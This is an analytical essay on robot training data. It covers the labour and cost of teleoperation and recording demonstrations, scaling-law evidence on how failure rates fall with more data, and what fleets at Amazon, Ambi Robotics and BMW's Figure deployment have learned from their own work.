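Teleoperation is more like factory work. Operators at a centre in Shandong work about 7.5 hours a day to meet a quota of acceptable recordings, and time spent on failed attempts doesn't count. They may repeat one sequence more than a thousand times. In 2024, Tesla offered up to $48 an hour for similar work in motion-capture suits. Fortune (2024) reported that applicants had to be between 5 foot 7 and 5 foot 11 and able to walk for over seven hours a day.

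Consent is a problem at home and at work. Tech Times reported that DoorDash had not published consent policies for Tasks or said how long it would keep the footage. DoorDash excluded California, Colorado, New York City and Seattle, which Tech Times attributes to their stricter privacy laws. At the garment factory, many workers don't know or ask where the videos go. Hadid and Khandekar (2026) reported in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* that factories in India have also asked staff to wear cameras. Employees can find it harder than gig workers to refuse, because the request comes from their employer.

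### Remote operators in customers' homes

A robot company can also collect demonstrations in customers' homes and have the customers pay part of the cost. 1X is trying this with NEO, a humanoid that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Merritt (2025) noted in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO still needed human help. In an early press trial, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one item of clothing, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all of these movements, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

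When NEO doesn't know how to do a job, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who guides the robot through it. The recording then helps train the model. The employee can't connect without permission, so this works better for planned jobs than for helping a robot that gets stuck halfway through the laundry. Owners can also control NEO themselves with a headset and an app. At first, 1X blocks cooking altogether.

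Lights on NEO's head change colour while an employee is controlling it. 1X promises to blur people in the employee's view and lets owners mark rooms as off limits, but letters left on a table would still be visible, and NEO can't clean the rooms it is kept out of. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the employee can also hear the home. Sharing data for training is optional, although 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes it as part of a social contract with the first buyers.

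Each robot occupies one operator during a session. If a NEO needs an hour of help every day and an operator can fit in six hours of sessions, one operator can serve six robots. At $20 an hour, that help would cost about $600 a month per robot, which is more than the subscription. Sankaet Pathak, who runs the humanoid maker Foundation, told an interviewer in Sacra's *Shared Autonomy Over Teleoperation* that he couldn't see a company scaling to large fleets by teleoperation alone. He favours robots that do most of a task themselves and call on people for the rest.

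An opinion piece in The Robot Report suggests selling the remote labour openly, with operators working through robots in homes, hotels and care homes. This could be a good business if operators live where wages are lower, but the fleet would still depend on human labour unless the operators' share of the work fell.

It is hard to tell whether this is happening with NEO. In August 2026, OODA Loop reported that 1X planned to deliver the first robots by December but hadn't specified which functions would work without help. The evidence is better for narrower jobs. In Weave's laundry folding, for example, interventions halved with more training data, but a home robot has to improve as much across dozens of chores.

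### The bill for 876 million hours

Goldberg's 100,000-year gap comes to 876 million hours. If each paid hour produced an hour of data, and people worked 2,000 hours a year, closing it would take

$$\frac{876{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} = 438{,}000 \text{ worker-years}$$

At $118 an hour, it would cost about $103 billion. That is about 17 times what investors put into humanoid robots in 2025 ($6 billion, according to Tech Times). At the Chinese price for data recorded without a robot, it would cost $13 billion to $38 billion.

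The estimated number of workers is much too low for teleoperation, because people spend most of their paid time on setup, resets and failed attempts. The next table uses the measured rates instead, with a 7.5-hour day at AgiBot.

| Way of recording | Paid hours per hour of data | Worker-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| No time lost | 1 | 438,000 |
| Head-height camera, Lee and colleagues | 1.3 | 584,000 |
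| Teleoperation, Lee and colleagues | 4.3 | 1.9 million |
| Teleoperation, AgiBot's busy station | 12.5 | 5.5 million |
| Teleoperation, AgiBot's average | 68 | 30 million |

Teleoperation would also need about four million robots recording every day for a year at the busy station's pace, but manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total. Simple arms are cheaper and easier to make, but even a low-cost two-armed station costs around $20,000, according to *HumanScale* (2026). Hiring more operators won't solve the cold-start problem if there are too few robots to collect the data that would make robots useful.

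Neither calculation accounts for variety. According to FreshPlaza, operators at the Beijing centre repeat one fruit-washing sequence 500 times, and a robot probably learns far less from the 500th repetition than from the first. Zhongyu Li, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Huxiu that repeating one video 100,000 times adds very little useful information. JD's plan has an advantage here, since 600,000 people recording 17 hours each would capture many more homes and habits than 5,000 people recording full-time for a year.

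Developers may also need far fewer hours. Generalist's half a million hours would cost $59 million at $118 each. The brokerage GF Securities estimates that practical robots need at least 10 million hours, which would cost $1.2 billion at the same rate. Micro1's head of robotics data thinks the field probably needs billions of hours. Because these estimates differ so widely, the total cost depends much more on the number of hours needed than on the hourly price.

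### Data from ordinary work

Cameras on people at their normal jobs could make recording much cheaper, because an employer already pays for the work. The roboticist Hao-Shu Fang told IBM that he wants to record everyday manual work with sensors for vision, touch and body position, an approach he calls "perioperation". Tesla moved in this direction in 2025, when it replaced its motion-capture suits with helmet cameras and backpacks worn by factory workers, although the packs are obtrusive, weighing 30 to 40 pounds according to Tech Times.

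AI-directed labour, the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion, would make this easier, because workers would already be wearing cameras. The AI's instructions would label each recording with what the worker was trying to do, and its checks would show whether the attempt succeeded. The AI could also vary the data, for example by telling a packer to try a different grip. If 10 million people worked this way for 2,000 hours a year, they would record 20 billion hours a year without needing any working robots. Even at Causo's figure of five usable minutes an hour, that would yield almost 1.7 billion hours of data, nearly twice Goldberg's gap.

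Much of the data would be repetitive, since a sewing-machine operator may work on the same seam all day. Unplanned moments add a little variety. Jacobs reports in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores* that the data company Sunain values ordinary home recordings because people interrupt themselves, for instance by leaving the stove to turn off a tap. Recording touch would also cost extra. The *DexViTac* device slowed people by about a tenth, so at a wage of $20 an hour, the lost output could cost an employer around $2 an hour, more than the garment factory's bonus.

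Karl Pertsch, another roboticist IBM interviewed, thinks developers will still need a large amount of robot data to teach fine control. He expects the cost of this data to fall rapidly once robots collect it during useful work. Developers might then use footage of people to prepare robots for their first jobs, and the robots' own recordings to teach them fine control.

Workers may also want more money once they know what the recordings are for. If half the footage were usable, 876 million hours would cost about $2.5 billion at the garment factory's bonus rate, before equipment and processing. A bonus ten times as large would raise that to $25 billion, still only a quarter of what teleoperation would cost.

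## How much skill each further hour of data buys

The cost of training robots depends mostly on how many hours of data they need, which depends on how quickly more data reduces their mistakes. Researchers describe this relationship with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data, model size or computation. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which each doubling of the data removes the same percentage of the remaining error.

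Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which introduced GEN-1's predecessor in November 2025, uses a simple version:

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of pretraining data, $L$ is the model's error after post-training, and $D_c$ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much more data helps. If the data grows by a factor of $k$, the error changes by a factor of $k^{-\alpha}$, so halving the error requires

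$$k=2^{1/\alpha}$$

The data requirement grows by a factor of 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, about 10 if it is 0.3, and 1,024 if it is 0.1. A developer with 10,000 hours of data would need 40,000 hours if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and over 10 million if it is 0.1.

### What GEN-0 measured

GEN-0's full dataset contained 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, then gave them the same post-training on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. Different people collected the pretraining and post-training data, in different places. More pretraining data reduced the error on all 16 sets.

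The company also compared the models in blind tests on real robots. More pretraining again led to higher success rates, including when the models had only 5.6 hours of data for the tasks being tested. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, needed the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task data. Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving as training continued, while a model with 1 billion soon stopped.

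The error $L$ measures how badly a model predicts the next action in a recording, not how often a robot fails. Two robots can have the same average error but very different failure rates. One whose movements are always half a millimetre off may pack every phone correctly, while another that copies people almost perfectly but closes its gripper too early may drop every phone.

Even a reliable measure of mistakes at each step wouldn't be proportional to the share of jobs that fail. If a job has 20 steps and a robot fails each one 4% of the time, it fails 56% of jobs. Halving the failure rate per step lowers this to 33%, a drop of less than half. The blind tests show that pretraining helps real robots, but the company fitted its formula to prediction error, not to the robots' success rates.

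Generalist AI says the formula can predict how well a model would handle clothes after training on a billion recordings, but its written account gives no value for $\alpha$ or $D_c$. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much the next 270,000 hours would reduce the error. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, so it could double its data in about six months. Doubling the data would cut the error by 19% if $\alpha$ is 0.3, but by 7% if it is 0.1.

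The announcement also claims that robotics is no longer limited by data. This is plausible if it refers to how quickly the company can collect recordings, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that more data kept improving the company's robots.

It also concludes that quality and variety matter more than volume. The company compared eight pretraining datasets, ranging from recordings of specific tasks to recordings of people doing anything they liked. The differences were small. On dexterity tasks, the worst dataset led to an error 4.6% higher than the best.

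The ranking also depended on the measure. One mixture had the highest prediction error on two of three groups of tasks, but ranked first on two of three by a second measure, which penalises proposed movements unlike the recorded ones. The published comparison omits the datasets' sizes, so quality is hard to weigh against volume. Lowering the error by 4.6% through volume alone would take about 16% more data if $\alpha$ is 0.3, but two and a half times as much if $\alpha$ is 0.05.

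### Counting places and objects instead of hours

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) provides better evidence for the value of variety. People recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers, and real robots made more than 15,000 attempts. The two main tasks were pouring from a bottle (with its cap on) into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately, and always tested the robot somewhere new or with a new object.

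Testers gave each step up to three points. The gap between the robot's score and a perfect one shrank roughly as a power law of the number of places or objects. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reports exponents from 0.446 to 0.844. At these rates, halving the gap takes 2.3 to 4.7 times as many places or objects.

Performance followed no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. After about 50 demonstrations in each place, more added very little. The largest dataset had over 6,400 demonstrations with 64 objects in 16 places, but performance levelled off at 800 demonstrations.

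The researchers used this to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the demonstrations for both tasks in one afternoon, 50 in each of 32 places. The robots then succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places.

For a fleet, this suggests that $D$ should depend more on the number of different situations than on the number of hours. A thousand robots in a thousand homes would add far more to $D$ than a thousand robots in one warehouse, which supports Paxton's argument about narrow jobs. But the result may not hold for every skill, since extra environments made little difference when Ai2 trained robots to pick up objects.

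Each fitted curve also has only six points, too few to tell whether the error would eventually stop falling. The researchers predicted that a 99% score on the mouse task would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, 37 times as many as they had used, but they did not test this. They also found that prediction error on recordings often didn't match performance on a real robot, which is a good reason to be cautious about GEN-0's curves.

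### Exponents for failure rates

Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers on robot models to find out how failure rates fall with more data. About 13% of the papers tested more than one amount of data, model size or computation. For each experiment with at least three amounts of data, Sartor and Thompson fitted

$$\text{failure rate}=\left(\frac{A}{D}\right)^{\alpha}+E$$

where $A$ sets the scale and $E$ is the failure rate that would remain with unlimited data. The table gives average exponents from their review, without the minus signs they use, and the range for the 2024 experiments on places and objects. The last column shows how much more data it would take to halve the failures that data can remove.

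| What the exponent covers | Number of curves | $\alpha$ | Increase in data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks | 27 | 0.155 | 87 times |
| All data experiments | 131 | 0.276 | 12 times |
| Real robots | 24 | 0.357 | 7 times |
| Familiar tasks | 15 | 0.389 | 6 times |
| New places and objects, two tasks | 6 | 0.446–0.844 | 2.3–4.7 times |

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks matters most for the flywheel. The average for unfamiliar tasks also has the larger relative uncertainty. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.094 to 0.216, so halving the removable failures could take from about 25 to about 1,600 times as much data.

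These averages are weak evidence about large fleets. The largest dataset in a typical experiment was only ten times the size of the smallest, so most experiments didn't span the 12-fold increase in the table. A formula with three adjustable numbers can fit three points almost perfectly even if the real relationship is different. The averages also leave out curves with exponents outside 0 to 1, including cases where more data made the robot worse.

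Sartor and Thompson's data exponent for robots describes failed tasks, while the language-model exponent they compare it with, about 0.076, describes error in predicting words. They conclude that robots improve faster with data than language models do, but we can't tell from these two numbers which field gets more out of its data.

The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%. Raising that to 99% means cutting failures 33-fold. Assuming $E$ is zero, this would take about 18,000 times as much data at the real-robot exponent and over six billion times as much at the exponent for unfamiliar tasks. Since some robots already reach 99% on particular jobs, developers must have better ways to remove the last failures than collecting more of the same demonstrations.

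### Which data helps with new tasks

One way to get more from each hour is to use a different kind of data. Lin, Arora and colleagues tested this at the Toyota Research Institute in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*. They started with 523 hours of data from the robots they wanted to train, covering 403 tasks, then added other data such as labelled images, written descriptions of movements, videos of people and 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots. They compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones.

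Labelled images, written descriptions and recordings from other robots all helped with new tasks, but none of the additions made a clear difference to tasks the robots had already practised. The final model combined these sources and succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at new tasks in simulation. Lin and colleagues describe this as a 36.4% improvement over training on the original robot data alone.

Recordings from one kind of robot helped another with work it hadn't practised, which is encouraging for the idea that deployment, data and manufacturing could compound. But the new tasks still used familiar objects and surroundings, and the recordings were demonstrations, not data from paid work.

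The final model also learned long tasks from little data. With 200 demonstrations of each, it averaged 90.2% completion on three tasks, which included packing a string bag and putting away clean dishes. The tasks lasted about 93 seconds on average, so 200 demonstrations of one task amount to roughly five hours of recording.

Movements inferred from human video helped only when robot data was scarce, and the benefit faded as the researchers added more robot data. The value of an hour of video therefore depends on how much robot data the developer already has. Lin and colleagues compared kinds of data rather than amounts, so their main results don't include a new scaling exponent.

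### Robots that learned from their own work

Scaling laws provide little evidence about the flywheel. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a proposal for how robots could keep learning, points out that existing laws mostly describe training before deployment, the variety of the training data, or extra computation while a robot is working. They don't directly describe a robot that turns experience into a lasting skill and then has to learn something else. The best evidence on this kind of learning comes from experiments in which robots learned from their own attempts.

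Amin and colleagues used RECAP, the method described earlier, to train Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ on attempts tagged as good or bad. It increased successful folds per hour by about 50% after 600 attempts, or 20 hours of robot time if each attempt took two minutes. The measure combines speed with reliability, so failures didn't necessarily fall by the same proportion.

The robots managed this without human corrections, but the result doesn't show whether folding practice helps with anything else.

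Other teams have since tried their own versions of RECAP, with modest results. Wang and colleagues adapted it to train one policy on several tasks. On four long tasks, the policy scored 0.77, compared with 0.68 for one that only copied demonstrations. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a single round of RECAP raised average success on five tasks from 81.0% to 85.8%, but reduced it on phone packaging from 79.2% to 75.0%. Both teams were promoting rival methods, and the second ran only one round of a method designed for several.

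In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) sent a robot to work in Stanford's East Asia Library for two weeks. The robot photographed shelves, and a vision-language model identified the books. The library's catalogue provided a way to check the model's answers. Software kept 5,019 of the 8,232 labelled images, and the researchers trained the model on them.

The share of library test images that the model read correctly rose from 32% to 72%. The model also got better at reading difficult text elsewhere, from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. This is the clearest example here of experience from one job helping with another task. But the library test had only 71 images, and the robot's movements didn't improve, because its arm moved through preset heights.

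The robot scanned 2,103 shelves, which librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours. People had to intervene 26 times, usually because the robot had drifted off course, and each intervention took less than five minutes. The interventions took at most a little over two hours in total, so the robot saved far more labour than it used, not counting the time to build and set it up.

But the catalogue gave the scanning robot an unusual advantage by supplying the correct answers. A robot folding towels has no such answers to check against, so someone usually has to judge whether it succeeded. Most of the scanning robot's improvement also came from the first hour and a half of data, even though it kept seeing new shelves after that.

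Wang and colleagues provide a better test of learning to move. Their sixteen robots worked on eight tasks for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of data. On the long tasks, such as making tea, the shared policy's score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. These scores are averages across the steps of a task and give half credit for small imperfections or a second try, so the robots may have finished fewer than 91% of tasks perfectly.

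How much an hour of data helped depended heavily on the learning method. With the same four-hour limit, one method reached 0.91, while a method that trained on successful attempts and human corrections reached 0.73, though it started from a weaker policy. A better algorithm can therefore partly substitute for a larger fleet.

Operators could take over whenever a robot needed help, and their corrections went into the training data, so some of the gain came from people rather than the robots' own movements. The grocery tests included different products, shelf layouts and instructions, but the fleet had practised all eight tasks.

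*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the largest of these experiments, used 96 robots and relied less on human corrections than the others. The robots first learned from demonstrations, then from people taking over when something went wrong. This raised average success on five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. After that, people only reset the scenes and marked attempts as successes or failures.

When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searched successful attempts for similar moments. Training then gave those matches extra weight. For example, if one robot missed the socket with a charging plug, the policy could train more on the movements that other robots had used successfully from nearly the same position.

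The researchers tested each policy in 120 attempts on two robots that hadn't contributed any training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

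By learning from their own attempts, the robots eliminated an average of 86% of their remaining failures. Their success rate was also an average of 16.7 percentage points higher than that of people controlling the same kind of robot remotely.

The method learns its movements only from successes, so the result is also evidence against the claim in *Moneyball for Physical AI* that routine successes have no value. Failures still matter because they show which successes are worth studying.

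Fleet size made a large difference. With collection time per robot fixed, six times as many robots produced about six times as much experience. On phone packaging, increasing the fleet from 16 to 96 robots raised success from 86.7% to 98.3%. Failures therefore fell from 16 to 2 in 120 attempts. If this followed a power law without a lower limit, the exponent would be

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(16/2)}{\ln(96/16)}\approx 1.16$$

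This is much higher than any average from the literature review, but two failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.35 to 2. Performance didn't improve steadily either. Training with eight robots left the policy worse than before at both phone packaging and stool assembly. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not produce enough varied successes to match their failures.

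The experiment gives strong evidence that a group of robots can improve at a task together with little human correction once they have a good start. It doesn't show that they can learn new tasks this way, because each task had its own policy and test. The robots worked at tabletop stations set up for the experiment, where staff could reset each scene. A customer's workplace would be more varied and might have no one available to put the phone parts back.

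### A plausible range

The evidence is consistent with failure rates falling as a power of hours of data, with an exponent of about 0.15 to 0.45 and a reasonable middle value of 0.3. The lower end is better for tasks the robots haven't practised, and the upper end for familiar tasks on real robots. Exponents as high as 0.8 are possible when the data keeps coming from new places or includes new objects. I wouldn't use the exponent of 1.16 from phone packaging to forecast a whole fleet, since it comes from one task and two fleet sizes.

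The high exponents for places and objects can be consistent with lower ones for hours. Suppose failures fall in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of different situations, and $N$ grows in proportion to $H^\beta$, where $H$ is the total hours worked. Then failures fall in proportion to $H^{-\alpha\beta}$. If $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.5$, the exponent for hours is 0.3. A fleet that expands into new homes would have a $\beta$ close to 1, while one that works longer at the same stations would have a much lower $\beta$.

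The useful share of hours is harder to estimate. In the 2024 experiments, the first 50 of 120 demonstrations in each place, or about 40%, provided most of the benefit. In the dataset with several objects in each place, the share was about 12%. For the library robot, it was 25% of the six hours that Grannen and colleagues give for image collection, or about 4% of the full 40-hour deployment.

Plausibly, then, 4% to 40% of early or varied data is useful, but the share could fall much further if robots stay in the same job. If a robot learned most of what a site could teach it in an hour and a half and then worked there for 2,000 hours, less than one hour in a thousand would be useful. The gains from 16 to 96 robots suggest that careful selection can keep more of the data useful, at least while the robots still fail often enough to learn from.

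Many of the exponents come from datasets that already contain repetition, so a forecast that uses them and also discounts hours for repetition would count the same waste twice. Where a separate discount is appropriate, a constant one delays progress without changing the exponent. If only 10% of hours are useful, for example, a fleet needs ten times as many hours to reach the same skill, or about 3.3 extra doublings of its data.

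## What warehouse and factory fleets have learned from use

Amazon has more than a million robots, while the largest experiment on robots learning from their own work used 96. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* dates the millionth to 30 June 2025, and the latest count, in Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), is still "more than a million". Robotics & Automation News (2025) puts the fleet at 1,000 in 2013, so it doubled about every 14 months on average over twelve years. That is close to the yearly doubling Davidson and Hadshar expect once robots are skilled. But *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an Amazon robot that puts items on shelves, reports that staff were still doing this by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

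Most of Amazon's million robots are small platforms that carry whole shelves to workers, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). Arms that handle single objects are a minority, and BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* reports that some types of robot work across many sites while others have stayed in one building. The fleet has therefore produced a huge amount of routing data, which records where robots were and where they were going, and far less handling data, which records what happened when a robot touched something.

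### Traffic in Amazon's warehouses

The shelf-carrying robots save labour mainly because workers no longer have to walk between the shelves. They stand at a station, and the robots bring the shelves to them. This gain comes from the changed layout and doesn't require the robots to learn anything.

A large fleet creates traffic jams, though, and Amazon developed a set of AI models called DeepFleet to reduce them. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes each robot $i$ at time $t$ by four facts:

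$$s_t^i=(p_t^i,\ \theta_t^i,\ g_t^i,\ \ell_t^i)$$

The models take as input each robot's position, heading and goal, and whether it is carrying a load. They use a few seconds or more of this history to predict what each robot will do next, such as move forward, turn, unload or wait. The robots' logs record what each robot actually did next, so nobody has to label the data.

Amazon tested four model designs on a week of traffic from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of training. The best overall predicted each robot's next action from its nearest neighbours and was trained on about 5 million robot-hours. Its forecasts for the next 60 seconds misplaced robots by 8.7 metres on average, and its estimate of the time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. A design that treated the floor as an image was trained on 3 million robot-hours, and its errors were 25 metres and 187%. A third design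 had 2 million robot-hours and about one-seventieth as many adjustable parameters as the image model, yet its errors were 10.8 metres and 14%. The choice of design evidently mattered more than the amount of data, although the two better designs also benefited from more data as Amazon enlarged them.

These results are about predicting traffic. *Amazon's Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%* (Ticong, 2025) reports a separate claim, from Amazon's announcement, that DeepFleet makes robots travel 10% more efficiently. Without a comparison between matched floors, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the learned models and how much from other changes to the routing software. Even if the 10% figure is right, the gain is modest. If robots spent all their time travelling, a 10% cut in travel time would let the fleet make 11% more trips, about the same increase as it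 got from two months of growth at its average pace.

DeepFleet also needed very little of the fleet's output. A million robots running at once would produce its 5 million hours of training data in five hours. A fleet of 10,000 on equally crowded floors would take three weeks, so Amazon could have trained these models with far fewer than a million robots.

The models generalize to buildings outside their training data, which covers both storage floors and floors where robots sort packages. But they couldn't help a robot pick up a mug, because the four facts in each record don't include grip, weight or friction.

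### Picking packages from a pile

The clearest evidence that a handling fleet improved from its own work comes from Robin, an Amazon robot arm with eight suction cups. It lifts packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and places them on mobile robots. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that by September 2023 the Robin arms had handled over 2 billion packages and were picking as many as 6 million a day.

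Engineers originally wrote rules for choosing which package to pick next, such as the highest one in the pile or the one least covered by others. These rules fail predictably. For example, a tall package may be the highest in the pile but topple when the robot lifts it. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour et al., 2023) describes the replacement, a fairly simple model that estimates the chance that a pick will succeed. Its most useful inputs include the package's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of suction cups touching it. The robot then tries the most promising pick that its arm can reach without a collision.

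Amazon ran the rules and the model side by side across the fleet, with about 1.16 million picks for each. Success rose from 92.28% to 93.73%, which means the share of failed picks fell by

$$1-\frac{72{,}789/1{,}160{,}005}{89{,}378/1{,}158{,}353}\approx 19\%$$

Both methods used the same kind of arm in the same warehouses over the same period, so new hardware or a redesigned site can't explain the difference. But the test compares a learned model with hand-written rules, not a large fleet with a small one.

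The size of the training set suggests that a small fleet would have been enough. The model learned from about 395,000 picks, or 0.2% of the 200 million packages the arms handled during the evaluation. Nearly 60,000 of those picks were failures, which the researchers deliberately overrepresented. At the failure rate under the old rules, a fleet picking 5 million packages a day would produce that many failures in under four hours, and a fleet one-hundredth the size would take about two weeks.

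Li and colleagues also found that retraining on more recent data improved the model. The newer dataset was larger (395,000 picks against 230,000), so its recency and size may both have helped.

Amazon's Robin arms are an exception to Paxton's argument that working robots run out of failures. At 6 million picks a day and 93.73% success, they still fail about 376,000 times. Amazon can tolerate these failures because the robot can usually try again.

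If the failure rate fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.3 (the middle of the plausible range), cutting it from 6.3% to 1% would take about 456 times as much data, or 180 million picks. The fleet makes that many in a month and had already handled 2 billion packages, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Li and colleagues identify missing information as one obstacle. The distribution of weight inside a package affects whether the suction cups hold, but cameras can't detect it. More robots with the same sensors would produce more recordings without that information.

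### Putting items on crowded shelves

Stowing is harder than lifting packages from a belt. The robot described by Hudson and colleagues has to fit an unfamiliar item into a fabric bin that already holds other items behind elastic bands, which stop things falling out.

The robots rely heavily on special hardware. The gripper has a conveyor belt built into each side to feed an item into the bin, and a thin metal plank that pushes other items aside to make room. A second machine holds the elastic bands open. Hudson and colleagues conclude that the robot's shape makes the task manageable. Each worker supplies three robots, after checking every item and removing unsuitable ones such as liquids. This manual work limits how far the fleet can grow without more workers.

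The robots had made over 500,000 stows in one warehouse, which is about 2,200 hours of work at their average pace in March 2025. That month they stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. Of 100,000 recent attempts, 85.9% succeeded. In another 9.3%, the robot kept hold of the item and could try again later. The remaining 4.8% were defects, mostly dropped items, or about a dozen per robot per hour. Damage was rare, at 0.24%, but at 14 billion stows a year that rate would mean 34 million damaging incidents.

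As with Robin, Amazon replaced rules with a model trained on past attempts, here to predict which item would fit in which bin. It randomly assigned arriving shelves to the rules or the model. The robots averaged 307.6 items an hour with the rules and 326 with the model, an improvement of 6% (Hudson and colleagues say about 7%). Both rates come from a single station and are well above the robots' usual pace, so they don't show that the robots had become faster than people.

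Ordinary work also gave the model too little variety to learn from. The robot's rules made it always put the largest possible item into the smallest available space, so almost all the recordings showed tight fits. The researchers therefore had the robot make riskier or random choices up to 5% of the time. This is a cheaper form of the exploration Paxton recommends, because the robot keeps earning money while it explores.

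The data also goes out of date. Whenever engineers changed how the robot moved, they had to collect new examples to retrain the model. A fleet's total working hours can therefore greatly overstate how much data it has for its current robots, especially while developers are still improving them quickly.

Amazon still has few of its most capable handling robots. It has used its Vulcan arm, which has force sensors, in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025, and Infobae reports that the company won't expand Vulcan's use until 2027. At one site, Vulcan can handle about 750,000 different items, according to TechSpot's *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce*.

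Amazon unveiled another robot, Blue Jay, in October 2025. It had several arms for sorting and moving packages, and Amazon credited AI for the speed of its development, which took about a year. Amazon shelved Blue Jay in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026). A spokesperson told reporters that it had only been a prototype, though TechBriefly's *Amazon shuts down Blue Jay warehouse robotics project after six months* (2026) notes that the original announcement hadn't made this clear. TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* reports that other robots will reuse its technology. Owning the world's largest robot fleet didn't guarantee that Amazon's next handling robot would be worth keeping, but companies cancel projects for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about learning.

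### Ambi's sorting machines

Ambi Robotics, Goldberg's company, has far fewer machines than Amazon, but they all handle objects. Goldberg says its first 100 million packages took 200,000 hours, which is equivalent to 25 robots each running 2,000 hours a year for four years. In February 2026, Ambi reported totals of over 250,000 hours and 150 million packages in a press release carried by AM 920 The Answer, *Ambi Robotics Expands AmbiOS Physical AI Platform with AI Skill Suite*.

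In January 2025, Ambi Robotics introduced PRIME-1, a model that it pretrained on images from this work without human labels. RoboticsTomorrow's *Ambi Robotics Deploys PRIME-1* (2025) reports that the training set contained 20 million images from 150,000 hours of operation, about 1% of all the data collected. At roughly 130 images an hour, Ambi evidently used a small sample from many hours of work instead of everything from a few. The data left out may also be useful, since a company might exclude data because training on it costs too much.

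It is hard to tell how much PRIME-1 improved the robots. The 2026 press release claims "superhuman performance" with over 99.9% uptime, but uptime measures how often a machine is available, not how often its picks succeed. Goldberg writes that the robots drop a package a few times an hour. At 500 packages an hour, three drops would be a drop rate of 0.6%. That is low, but measuring what the data contributed would require an earlier rate for the same machines.

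Speed is also hard to judge, because the totals are round numbers. The first totals work out to 500 packages an hour, and the packages and hours added since then work out to 1,000. But if the first 100 million packages were really 120 million, the newer rate would fall to 600.

Ambi's robots learned their first skills in simulation, where they train 10,000 times faster, the company told Robotics & Automation News (2024). Ambi has since updated its models with newer data about once a month, according to a news report republished by Ambi Robotics. Data from the fleet may well have steadily improved the robots, but each update could also have included better algorithms.

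Ambi's evidence that skills carry over to new tasks is its stacking machine, which it says reached the market three times faster thanks to data from its growing fleet. But engineers who have already built one warehouse robot should be quicker with the second anyway, and this machine learned to stack in simulation. SiliconANGLE's *Ambi Robotics advances physical AI by licensing its hard-earned robot skills* (2026) reports that Ambi now licenses its picking, placing and inspection skills for other companies' robots, which may provide a better test. If those robots have different arms and grippers and still need little new data, that would be good evidence that the skills aren't tied to Ambi's own machines.

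### Figure's humanoids at BMW

A much smaller example is BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's second humanoid, Figure 02, loaded sheet-metal parts onto a fixture for welding robots. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of work and 90,000 parts over 11 months. That is equivalent to one robot working ten-hour shifts, five days a week, for 25 weeks. BMW confirms the figure of 30,000 cars but gives the period as ten months (Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*).

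These totals average 72 parts an hour. At three parts per load, the robot completed a load every two and a half minutes, although BMW's process allowed only 84 seconds. It may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the production line. Figure also aimed for more than 99% of loads to be correct in each shift, with no human interventions, but its account doesn't report the results. At the average pace, a 99% success rate would mean two or three bad loads in a ten-hour shift.

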